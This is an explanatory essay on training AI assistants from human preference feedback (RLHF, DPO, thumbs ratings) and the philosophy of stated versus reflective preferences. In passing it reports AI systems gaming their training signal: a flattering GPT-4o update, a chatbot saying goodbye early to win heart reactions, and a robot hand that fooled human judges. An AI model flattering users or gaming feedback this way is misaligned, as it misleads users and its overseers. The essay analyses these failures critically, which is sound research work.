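# Using stated user preferences to train AI: limits and normative grounding

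## How people's stated preferences train an AI model

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on people's opinions of their output. People pick the better of two answers, score an answer on a scale, or click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers then adjust the model to produce more of what people favoured. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its use raises a problem older than AI, which is how far someone trying to serve a person well can rely on what that person says they want.

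Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to quit a salaried job and go freelance. The assistant praises the user's courage and predicts the user won't regret it. The user requests another version, and this time the assistant asks how many months of savings the user has and recommends finding two clients before giving notice. The user clicks thumbs-up on the first answer.

That click is a stated preference, meaning anything a person reports about what they prefer, whether by a button, a rating, a comparison or plain words. If the company had shown the two answers side by side and asked which was better, the reply would also have been an elicited preference, which is a stated preference given in response to a procedure. Such a preference may depend on the wording of the question or the layout of the screen. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from behaviour, such as the user continuing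 to chat after the flattering answer or resigning the next morning. A reflective preference is what the user would choose, by their own standards, after getting adequate information and thinking carefully. This user might have preferred the candid answer after learning how long freelancers in that trade wait for their first payment. The user's interest is what is in fact good for them, whether or not they prefer it, though philosophers disagree about whether interest is anything more than preference.

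All of these can agree. If the job is miserable and the savings are ample, the flattering answer pointed the right way, though for poor reasons. But the click alone doesn't show whether they agree. Economists knew of the gap long before chatbots. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice is not the same as preference, and Albert Hirschman's 1984 argument that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a user may enjoy praise and also wish to be less easily swayed by it.

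### From comparisons to a reward

Developers start by training a language model to predict text, which makes it fluent but prone to reproduce anything in its training data, including harmful material. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes later, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides its simplest form into four steps. First, annotators (people paid to judge outputs) rank possible answers by some criterion. Second, if several annotators judged the same answers, developers merge their rankings. Third, developers use the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. Fourth, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

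The method relies on comparisons because most people can tell which of two answers is better even if they couldn't write a good one themselves. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes some early projects in which annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, with no option for a tie. The developers still reduced each mark to a binary label, chosen or rejected, before training the reward model. The label "chosen" means only that the annotator judged an answer better than the one alternative on the screen, and both answers may be wrong.

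To turn these labels into scores, developers commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a judge picks A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and it approaches one as A's lead grows. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The scale therefore has no zero that would mark an answer as good enough.

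Suppose 100 judges read the two answers about the job and 75 pick the flattering one, A. The gap d between the two scores must then satisfy 0.75 = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). So 1 + exp(−d) = 4/3, which gives exp(−d) = 1/3 and d = ln 3, about 1.10. Training reaches the same figure by small corrections. The loss for each judgment is −ln of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. If P is the model's probability that a judge picks A, each vote for A raises the gap in proportion to 1 − P, and each vote for B lowers it in proportion to P. At a gap of 1.10, P is 0.75, so 75 increases of 0.25 cancel 25 decreases of 0.75 and the gap stops changing.

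The reward model doesn't receive the judges' reasons. The 75 may have liked A's advice, its warmth, or only its brevity. The model also doesn't receive any measure of how strongly the judges felt. The gap is 1.10 whether everyone found the choice very close or the 75 mildly preferred A while the other 25 thought it reckless. The data also leave out what happens after the resignation, because the judges decide before anyone has resigned.

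Hardly any real pair gets 100 judges, so the reward model has to generalise from single verdicts on many similar texts. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had three annotators compare how engaging the answers in each pair were. Training raised one reward model's agreement with unanimous verdicts from about 67% to 71%, but its agreement with a verdict drawn at random from the three stayed at 59 or 60%. So the model learned something that the annotators shared, but still couldn't predict a good part of any one person's judgment.

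John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a classical justification for putting a person's preferences on a single scale. They showed in 1947 that if someone's preferences obey a few axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), one utility function can represent them. Lambert thinks essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, since people's preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the question frames the options. A reward model can still predict choices fairly well on average, but the failure of the axioms weakens the case for reading its score as a measure of how much good an answer does.

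In the reinforcement learning step, the model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the model towards answers that score higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model is most reliable on answers like those that people judged. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the drift, where β sets the penalty's strength.

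The strictness affects how well the trained model reflects the minority of judges. At the optimum, the model's odds of giving A over B equal the starting odds multiplied by exp(d/β). For a gap of ln 3, that multiplier is 3 to the power 1/β. If the two answers were equally likely at the start and β is 1, the model ends up giving A 75% of the time, matching the share of judges who preferred it. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, and the model almost never gives the candid answer, even though a quarter of the judges preferred it.

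Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to the full pipeline, uses the same relation in reverse. An answer's reward can be inferred from how much more likely the assistant has become to give it since the start of training. Developers can therefore put that quantity straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. As Coyne points out, DPO leaves out the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, but it still depends on people's judgments, and nearly every question about what those judgments are worth remains.

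### Thumbs and comparisons, users and annotators

A thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another, and it carries only one bit of information. It is also the form of feedback that ordinary users are most likely to encounter. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback, most commonly through thumbs. They then tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, who disagreed about whether a thumb referred to the text on the screen or to the whole feature. Some of those asked to report something harmful skipped the thumbs and looked for another way to report it. The sample is too small to show how common these interpretations are, but it does show that users can interpret a thumb in different ways.

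A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so developers cannot use it to fit the difference in score between a preferred answer and a rejected one. They can instead train a classifier to predict whether an answer will get a reaction, or use an algorithm designed for ratings of single answers, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on heart emoji reactions in Meta's assistant. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages received a heart. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share of hearts to 10%, and labelled every answer without a heart as zero. An answer therefore got the same label whether the user disliked it, was satisfied but did not react, or had put the phone down.

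They then trained the assistant on predicted hearts along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A weight of 0.1 on predicted hearts raised the rate at which live users gave hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A weight of 0.3 raised the rate by 28%, from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, and lowered the helpfulness score by 16%. The assistant also began to say goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation, apparently because users tend to give hearts at the end.

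Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs ratings and decided against using them as a direct reward. Their users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, usually waiting for the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs favoured wordy answers over questions like the assistant's question about savings. Thumbs were also concentrated at the ends of chats, among thank-yous and compliments. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down varied with the activity, so the model could predict ratings well by recognising romantic role-play without assessing the reply. The team used predicted thumbs to rank candidate training examples and made annotators' comparisons the main reward.

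These two Meta groups also differ over whose judgment to prefer. Han and colleagues object that annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so training on their choices serves the researchers' idea of what users want. Nie and colleagues value annotators for much the same reason, because a developer can control the quality and composition of the data they produce. Both points seem right. Users know their own circumstances and bear the consequences, but they give feedback rarely and only when they feel like it. Annotators respond to every item, but they do so under instructions and are judging answers to other people's problems.

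Annotators may even judge better because the problem isn't their own. An annotator reading the exchange about the job is not the person being complimented. Lambert describes an open question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. But annotators are expensive. A small contract for comparisons costs around $500,000, and developers can expect to throw out much of the first batches.

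### Human feedback in 2025 and 2026 training

Human feedback is now one training signal among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the considerations behind the company's training rewards: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (its written account of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. OpenAI published the list after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

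In mathematics and programming, developers often don't need opinions, since a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes such checkable rewards as cheaper and less subjective than the alternatives. It also covers AI-generated feedback, in which a language model compares answers in place of an annotator, sometimes under a written set of principles. With rubrics, a developer defines quality as a set of explicit criteria, and an AI judge scores an answer on each and combines the scores into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

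No program can check whether someone should leave a job. For such questions, comparisons and rubrics are the two dominant forms of supervision, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). Rubrics still depend on human opinion, but it enters at an earlier stage. A criterion such as "asks about savings before giving advice" expresses somebody's view of good advice, and some researchers now derive their rubrics from preference data. Outsiders cannot tell how much a given product relies on any of these methods, because even the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown, as Lambert reports.

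Stated preferences can also shape a product without entering the reward. Before a release, OpenAI tests a new model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Han and colleagues found that, across ten model versions, the average predicted heart score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them. They propose blocking releases that score badly, provided that the score is used alongside other checks.

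### Two questions about the signal

A user's thumbs-up on a flattering answer might reflect their mood accurately but be poor evidence of what they would think in six months. This accuracy matters most to a developer who uses the thumbs-up to estimate something else important. If the developer instead aims to satisfy the user's stated preference for its own sake, the thumbs-up doesn't need to be evidence of anything else.

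The other question is why an assistant should act on a preference signal, even when it accurately reflects what someone wants. Coyne observes that work on RLHF rarely makes explicit what role annotators' judgments are supposed to play. Three positions answer both questions differently. The first holds that an assistant should satisfy the preferences people state, since they are the ones entitled to say what they want. The second holds that it should satisfy their reflective preferences, and treats clicks and comparisons as fallible evidence of them. The third holds that an assistant should follow norms and values that suit its role, as a good adviser does, and give people's preferences only the weight those norms allow.

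## The case for giving people what they say they want

A person can think that an assistant should satisfy stated preferences without thinking that people always know what is good for them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against this view but fairly state its basic rule, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as it can. Supporters reach this rule from different questions: what makes a life go well, who knows most about a life, who has the right to decide about it, or how a developer can convey a goal that nobody can write down.

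### Welfare

The desire-fulfilment theory of well-being holds that what is good in itself for people is getting what they want, and that stronger wants count for more. Chris Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, traces much of its appeal to the thought that nobody can benefit a person by giving them things they don't care about and never will. Pleasure seems a less reliable measure of well-being. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, repeats James Griffin's example of the dying Freud, who refused painkillers because he would rather think clearly in pain than feel a muddled euphoria. The drugs would have made Freud's last weeks more pleasant, but it is doubtful that those weeks would have been better for him.

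The underlying principle is that the final test of what is good for someone has to be what that person wants. The economist John Harsanyi called this preference autonomy. Earlier welfare economists, such as A. C. Pigou, used desires to measure satisfaction, which they thought was what mattered. Later ones, according to Heathwood, took welfare to be the fulfilment of preferences, so preferences became the target rather than evidence for it.

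Harsanyi also derived a rule for serving many people at once. Suppose that each person's preferences obey the axioms of rational choice, and that the moral preferences of whoever is judging obey them too. Suppose also that the judge favours any change that somebody wants and nobody opposes. The judge must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

in which every weight is positive. If the judge must also treat people equally, the weights are equal. The utilities reflect how strongly people want things, which Harsanyi proposed to infer from the risks they would take to get them.

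Training on comparisons doesn't compute this sum. Suppose 75 people each gain one unit from the flattering answer about going freelance, and 25 each lose four. The total is 75 − 100 = −25, so Harsanyi's rule favours the candid answer, although it loses the vote by three to one. Harsanyi also wanted to count the preferences people would have with full information and careful reasoning, and to exclude sadism, envy and malice. So although he named preference autonomy, he didn't think that what people say they want always determines what is good for them.

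### Knowledge

John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders also have less at stake. When they overrule someone on a purely personal matter, they have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false and which they may misapply even if true.

Developers know little about the individual circumstances of their millions of users. A rule such as "recommend six months of savings before anyone leaves a job" could be sound for most users but wrong for one whose partner earns enough for both, or whose job is making them ill. The user may never mention either fact, but an assistant that defers to the user's preference can still benefit from what the user knows.

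This argument is weaker when the question is about the outside world. Someone who asks whether two medicines interact doesn't know, and the answer they like better is no more likely to be true. The question about freelancing is mixed, since the user knows how miserable the job is but perhaps not how long freelancers wait for payment. Mill was also defending a person's right to make the decision, and put few limits on what advisers may say beforehand. He thought others could offer considerations to aid a person's judgment, and even press them on the person uninvited. The candid answer about savings is well within those limits.

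In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments against paternalism in Mill. One is utilitarian, and Dworkin thinks it can establish only a presumption against interference, which an outsider who really did know better could overcome. The other relies on the absolute value of free choice, which holds even when a person is badly informed.

### Respect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with a person against their will on the grounds that it will benefit or protect them. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, separates two objections: permitting paternalism may do more harm than good in the long run, or it may violate a right of autonomy whatever the results. The argument from respect uses the second objection. If a competent adult asks for help with a resignation letter, the assistant should write a good one. Even if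 it is right about the user's finances, it isn't entitled to write a weak letter on purpose.

It may seem odd to call a deliberately weak resignation letter interference, since it hardly prevents anyone from resigning. Some philosophers therefore argue that the wrong is substituting one's own judgment for a competent adult's about which goals to pursue or how to pursue them. Writing a deliberately weak letter does that, even though the user can still write another.

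The argument from respect is the most robust of the four because it applies to foolish preferences as well as wise ones. But it covers only people's decisions about their own affairs, and most training signals aren't decisions of that kind. A user who gives a compliment a thumbs-up isn't asking for more compliments, and training on that rating affects the answers other users get. A developer who declines to train on it overrides nobody's decision. Respect therefore supports following a user's instructions much more directly than it supports optimising for ratings.

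### Goals that nobody can write down

Researchers originally turned to comparisons because reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks no programmer can write one that captures what people mean. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Writing a formula for a good backflip would have been laborious, so people watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked closer to a backflip. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

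Good advice, like a backflip, can be easier to recognise than to specify. A written rubric can require an assistant to ask about savings, but it's much harder to specify when to ask, or how to ask without sounding dismissive, even though people can often recognise tact when they read it.

The method fails when people can't recognise success. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it into thinking it was grasping the object. *Preferences*, a section of an AI safety textbook, adds that human feedback becomes infeasible as tasks grow too complex for people to judge.

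Even where the method worked, the people comparing clips were judging which movement looked more like a backflip, whether or not they wanted one. A developer who thinks an assistant should follow professional norms could likewise ask annotators which of the answers a good adviser would give. So the difficulty of specifying goals is a strong reason to collect human judgments, but almost no reason to treat people's approval as the goal.

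### Russell's proposal

In a 2019 book, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed three principles for building AI systems. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell relies on the uncertainty to keep the machine open to correction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues had worked out this reasoning in a simple model in 2017. A machine can take an action worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. Acting immediately is worth the average of U, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the machine asks first and the person allows the action only when U is positive, asking is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never lower than either alternative. Suppose there is a 60% chance that resigning today is worth +10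 to the user and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Sending the resignation letter without asking is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average. Asking first is worth 6 on average, because the user blocks the bad case.

This assumes that the user can tell which case they are in. If the user approves every good proposal and also a fraction q of the bad ones, asking is worth 6 − 8q. At q = 0.5, asking is still worth 2. Once q exceeds 0.75, the value is negative, and the user would be better off if the machine did nothing.

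Russell's proposal goes far beyond stated preferences, because he uses "preferences" to mean everything a person cares about, over the whole future. He imagines the person watching films of two possible lives and choosing between them. No rating could express preferences this broad, though ratings, statements and actions are all evidence of them. Any of this evidence can mislead, and Russell points out that the Go champion Lee Sedol made losing moves against the program AlphaGo without wanting to lose.

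Learning from such behaviour requires a model of how people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that the most common one is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, and β absorbed into the scores, this is the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models. Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, so they average out over many comparisons. A consistent weakness for praise wouldn't average out, and the machine would record it as a preference.

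Learning people's biases along with their preferences doesn't fully solve this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues their goals imperfectly and one who systematically works against them. Favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second, absurd one. Russell's machine therefore needs assumptions about human error that it can't learn from clicks alone, however many it observes.

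### Preferences based on false beliefs

Suppose a thirsty person wants to drink from a river, not knowing that the water is polluted and will make them ill. The usual response is to count only what the person would want if informed, rather than what they actually want. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends counting actual desires. Quenching the thirst is good in itself for the drinker, but the illness then frustrates many other desires, so drinking leads to a life with less desire satisfaction overall. A theory based on actual desires can therefore count the drink as a mistake.

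I think this reply successfully defends the theory of welfare, but it makes the theory less useful as a reason for an assistant to do what people ask. A request expresses one desire, while the theory adds up all of a person's desires, including future ones. An assistant that recommends drinking from the river because the user wants a drink now is not maximising the user's total satisfaction.

Supporters who rely on respect have a different reply. Mill imagined someone about to cross an unsafe bridge with no time for a warning. A bystander may pull the person back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is only possible, the bystander should warn the person and let them choose. This is close to what Arneson calls soft paternalism, which permits interference only when a choice isn't substantially voluntary. An assistant could likewise mention the savings problem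 and then help with the letter. Once warned, the user is entitled to act on the preference, even if it is unwise. Training on ratings may still discourage such warnings, because users could mark them down.

### Parfit's stranger

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. If every fulfilled desire benefits the person who has it, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which Parfit finds implausible. (Philosophers often call this case the stranger on the train, though this version has no train in it.)

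One reply is to count only desires about one's own life. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much, since a devoted fan plausibly benefits when their team wins. Another reply is to require awareness. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends the view that a person benefits only if they both desire something and are aware of it. This implies that a partner's secret affair does not harm someone who never finds out. Some defenders accept that the stranger's recovery does benefit Parfit. Heathwood defends the simple theory against the polluted river case but thinks it is probably false because of cases like the stranger.

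An annotator picks the better answer to a stranger's question and never learns what happened next, like the person in Parfit's example who wants a stranger to be cured and never hears whether she was. Satisfying this preference doesn't plausibly improve the annotator's own life, so the welfare argument gives developers no reason to satisfy it for its own sake. The argument supports promoting the stranger's welfare, and the annotator's choice is at most evidence about that. Counting the annotator's preference alongside the stranger's welfare would also distort the total. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* raises this problem for Harsanyi, because summing preferences that come from pure concern for others counts those others' welfare more than once.

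A defender can reply that preferences sometimes deserve weight even when satisfying them benefits nobody. For example, people follow a dead person's wishes about their remains, and it isn't obvious that they do so for that person's benefit. But those wishes concern the person's own body, and an annotator has no comparable claim over a stranger's career.

### Adaptive preferences

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster argued in 1982 that people do this too, and called the results adaptive preferences. Because the fox no longer wants the grapes, a count of unsatisfied preferences shows no loss when it gets none. Elster distinguished adaptation from learning by whether the change in preference reverses when circumstances change back. A farm worker who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned something, and would then still prefer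 the city after moving back. If the preference flips with each move, it is adaptation. Adaptation also happens without the person intending it, unlike a Stoic's deliberate effort to want less.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum found the same problem in severe poverty. Sen cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but only about one in forty widows described their health as ill or indifferent, although widows were among the most deprived people there. These were reports about health rather than preferences, but anyone who allocated care by complaints would have passed over the widows. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who didn't protest about their conditions until a government programme showed them alternatives. They then began demanding clean water and electricity.

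Feedback on an assistant could hide deprivation in the same way, even when it accurately reflects the user's satisfaction. A tenant whose landlords have never repaired anything might give a thumbs-up to tips on living with damp, without knowing that the law requires the landlord to fix the damp.

Counting fulfilled desires can also overstate a person's well-being when new desires are created. Parfit imagines someone with a free lifetime supply of an addictive drug that creates a powerful desire for another dose every morning. The doses are neither pleasant nor painful. A theory that adds up fulfilled desires implies that the addict is better off, which few people would accept. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and a theory that counts only attraction could exclude the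 desire for the drug. A user might open the same chatbot every morning for either reason, and a developer couldn't determine which from usage data alone.

Defenders of the desire theory disagree about how well it handles people who adapt to bad situations. Heathwood concedes that it may be unable to explain what is wrong in such cases. Harriet Baber argued in 2007 that many deprived people still want more and are choosing the best of a few poor options, so the theory can count their wider preferences as frustrated. That seems right about many cases, but a feedback button doesn't record those wider preferences. In 2009, Donald Bruckner defended some adaptive preferences outright. Someone who comes to love chess after losing the ability to climb mountains hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

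The tenant also still has the right to act on their preference. Poverty doesn't make anyone incompetent, and an assistant that discounted poor people's requests would insult people who are already deprived. It could mention the right to repairs and then help with whatever the tenant chooses. But respect for the tenant's choice isn't a reason to treat that thumbs-up as proof that the same tips are good enough for the next tenant.

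### What the position needs from the evidence

An argument based only on respect supports training on a signal only if that signal expresses a person's decision about their own affairs. Instructions usually express such a decision. Because ratings usually don't, supporters of training on them have to argue from welfare, knowledge or the difficulty of specifying goals, and those arguments depend on facts about how people rate.

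The ratings would have to reflect something the person wanted before being asked to rate, and would keep wanting long enough to benefit from it. Errors in the ratings would also have to be mostly random, because if people consistently approve of a certain kind of bad answer, the model will learn to give it. In the resignation example, this would raise q, the share of bad proposals that the user approves.

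The case for training on users' ratings depends on evidence that users fare better when developers follow those ratings than when they overrule them. The ratings don't have to be nearly perfect, because the developers who would correct them also make mistakes, often about people they have never met.

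## The case for what people would want on reflection

Supporters of reflective preferences want developers to correct people's ratings by each person's own standards rather than by the developers' own idea of a good life. Philosophers call this idealisation, and it is most appealing when someone has made a simple factual mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands over box A has given Fred what he asked for without helping him.

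Other cases are harder. Suppose a user keeps asking an assistant whether a colleague is angry with them, though nothing in the messages they paste in suggests it. Each time the assistant tells them this, the user clicks thumbs-up and feels calm for about an hour, then starts worrying again. Over the months, the calm lasts for less and less time. The user's stated preference is clear, but the various tests for what they would want on reflection don't all support the same response.

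### Brandt: desires that survive the facts

In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test of desires that he called cognitive psychotherapy. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett explains that a person tests their own desire by repeatedly picturing relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nothing else may influence the outcome, including anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or relaxation techniques. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. Brandt applied the test to intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. He hoped that "rationally desired" could replace "good" in ethics, so that psychologists could check claims about what is good.

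Under Brandt's test, the user would have to picture, just as they feel the urge to ask for reassurance, that the colleague writes curtly to everyone and that the last forty reassurances wore off. If the desire for reassurance then faded, the assistant would have no reason to keep satisfying it. But the assistant couldn't carry out the test by arguing with the user, because users may defer to an assistant or want its approval, and Brandt excluded both influences.

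The desire might also survive reflection. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in early life that no amount of information removes them, and he counted these as rational. Sennett objects that the test therefore counts as rational the desires of a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger and of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing a job and a family. By the same reasoning, a user's desire for constant reassurance is rational if it has been firmly entrenched since childhood. Brandt could reply that "rational" here means only "not irrational" and isn't praise. But an assistant that used the test to decide which desires to serve would still reassure this user indefinitely.

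### Harsanyi: a calm and careful judgment

Harsanyi's test requires full information, careful reasoning and the state of mind best suited to rational choice. He called the preferences a person would have under these conditions "true" preferences, and used "manifest" preferences for those shown in their behaviour. State of mind matters for the anxious user, who may know all the facts at two in the morning and still be in no condition to weigh them.

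Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, applies the idea to drug addiction. An addict who decides after careful thought to quit, and shows they mean it by seeking medical help, has an informed preference to quit, even if they rarely resist the urge. But an addict can also have an informed preference to continue if they carefully decide they would be better off that way, as Harsanyi expected most dying patients to decide about addictive painkillers. On this view, the assistant should find out what the user would decide about the habit when calm. If the user would decide to cut down, the assistant should stop repeating the reassurance, even though the user will ask for it again tonight.

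Harsanyi also excluded compulsive preferences, which he called spurious. He gave the example of people who wash their hands extremely often for no obvious reason. Excluding them avoids Brandt's conclusion about entrenched habits. However, Harsanyi identified a compulsion partly by its conflict with the person's true preferences, so someone must first know those preferences to tell a compulsion from a very strong desire.

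### Railton: advice from a better-informed self

A perfectly informed version of the user would know what the colleague thinks and wouldn't need reassurance, so that version's wants may be a poor guide to what the actual user should do. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, addressed this problem by separating the person who gives the advice from the person who needs it. One of his examples is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller choosing between milk and water. Whatever Lonnie believes about them, milk would make him feel worse and water would make him feel better.

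Railton's test has two steps. The first is to imagine the actual person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of A's own body, mind, history and circumstances and of the laws that govern them. This idealized person, A+, also never makes mistakes about how to achieve a goal. The second step is to ask what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual situation. The answer determines what is good for A.

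In the reassurance case, A+ would know that the habit is making the anxiety worse and that the user would panic if the assistant suddenly refused to answer. A+ might want the user to ask once in the morning and then try to wait until the next day. The assistant would answer the first question and then help the user wait. A calm user might reach the same plan under Harsanyi's test, but only if they remembered how weak their resolve is at night, which Railton's test already takes into account.

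### Frankfurt: wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account relies on the desires that actual people have about their own desires, rather than on those of an imaginary person. He called these second-order desires. The most important kind is the second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. An unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and wants to act on the desire to abstain, while a willing addict is happy to act on the craving. Frankfurt was explaining what it is to be a person with free will, rather than what makes a life go well, but an assistant could use the distinction by asking how the user feels about the habit.

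If the user hates needing to ask, the user's own attitude gives the assistant a reason to hold back. Frankfurt's distinction gives no such reason when the user is content with the habit, even if they haven't noticed that the calm after each answer is getting shorter. Some users will never have thought about the habit. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are still just desires, so it isn't clear why they should have special authority. For example, the user may want to stop asking only because a partner mocks them for it. One could apply Brandt's test to that desire too, by checking whether it would survive once the user clearly understood where it came from.

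The tests differ most over a user who understands everything about the habit, feels the urge as strongly as ever, and wishes it would go away. Under Brandt's test, the urge is rational, and so is the wish to lose it if that wish also persists in light of the facts, but the test doesn't determine which should prevail. Frankfurt's distinction favours the wish, as does Harsanyi's test if the user formed it carefully. Under Railton's test, the assistant might have to keep giving some reassurance for a while because the user can't yet cope without it. So a developer's promise to serve users' reflective preferences doesn't settle how the assistant should treat this user.

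### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed a version of idealisation for a superintelligent AI that would shape humanity's future. The AI would first work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The extrapolation would also include how people would influence one another as they matured, because nobody's values develop in isolation.

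The condition about the people we wish we were combines a second-order desire with a prediction. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes hatred never justifies killing. If Fred's hatred diminished, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Killing Steve is therefore not part of Fred's volition, Yudkowsky's word for what someone wants in this extrapolated sense.

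The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, which makes the volition coherent. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. People's wishes about how to carry out the extrapolation would count too, and the AI could replace the whole procedure if humanity's volition favoured something else.

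Yudkowsky chose this indirect approach mainly because programmers have no special right to choose values for everyone, and because any list of principles they wrote now would preserve their moral mistakes. Slavery, once regarded as normal, now shocks people, and something they accept today may shock future generations just as much. Yudkowsky presented the proposal as provisional and said he might abandon it within a year.

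Three of Yudkowsky's terms are useful for smaller decisions. Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, spread is how unpredictable the wish is, and muddle is how much it contradicts itself. The assistant could point out that the user has asked the same question five times today and that nothing has changed since the first. This correction is short-distance because the user would probably accept it at once. A user who resents both being refused reassurance and being given it has muddled wishes. Yudkowsky wanted an early AI facing too much spread and muddle to stop guessing and call a programmer, but an assistant could ask the user instead.

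He also thought distant extrapolations should serve more as warnings than as instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's distant descendants will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can understand. That is a good reason not to destroy existing cheesecake, but it hardly justifies filling people's lives with it now.

### One vantage point for every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable because it relies on the idea of full information, and Connie Rosati made a similar case in 1995. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarises the argument they share. To judge which life would be best for someone, an adviser has to know what each possible life is like to live. Descriptions aren't enough, so the adviser needs to have the experiences. But an experience depends on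 the outlook of the person having it. A religious service feels different to someone who has never doubted than to someone who left the faith and came back, and nobody can have both outlooks at once.

The adviser could perhaps live each life in turn, forgetting each one before starting the next, and then remember them all at the end. But the adviser would have to compare them from one particular outlook, which would colour the memories of lives lived with other outlooks.

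This seems to me a serious problem for ranking whole lives, but an assistant rarely has to do that. Fred needs to know which box holds the diamond, and the anxious user needs a few facts about the habit. If we idealise preferences only by adding such facts, we give up trying to define everything that is good for a person. We also leave some questions open. For example, if a user asks whether to enter a monastery, there may be no fully informed preference for the assistant to discover.

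### An adviser too different to trust

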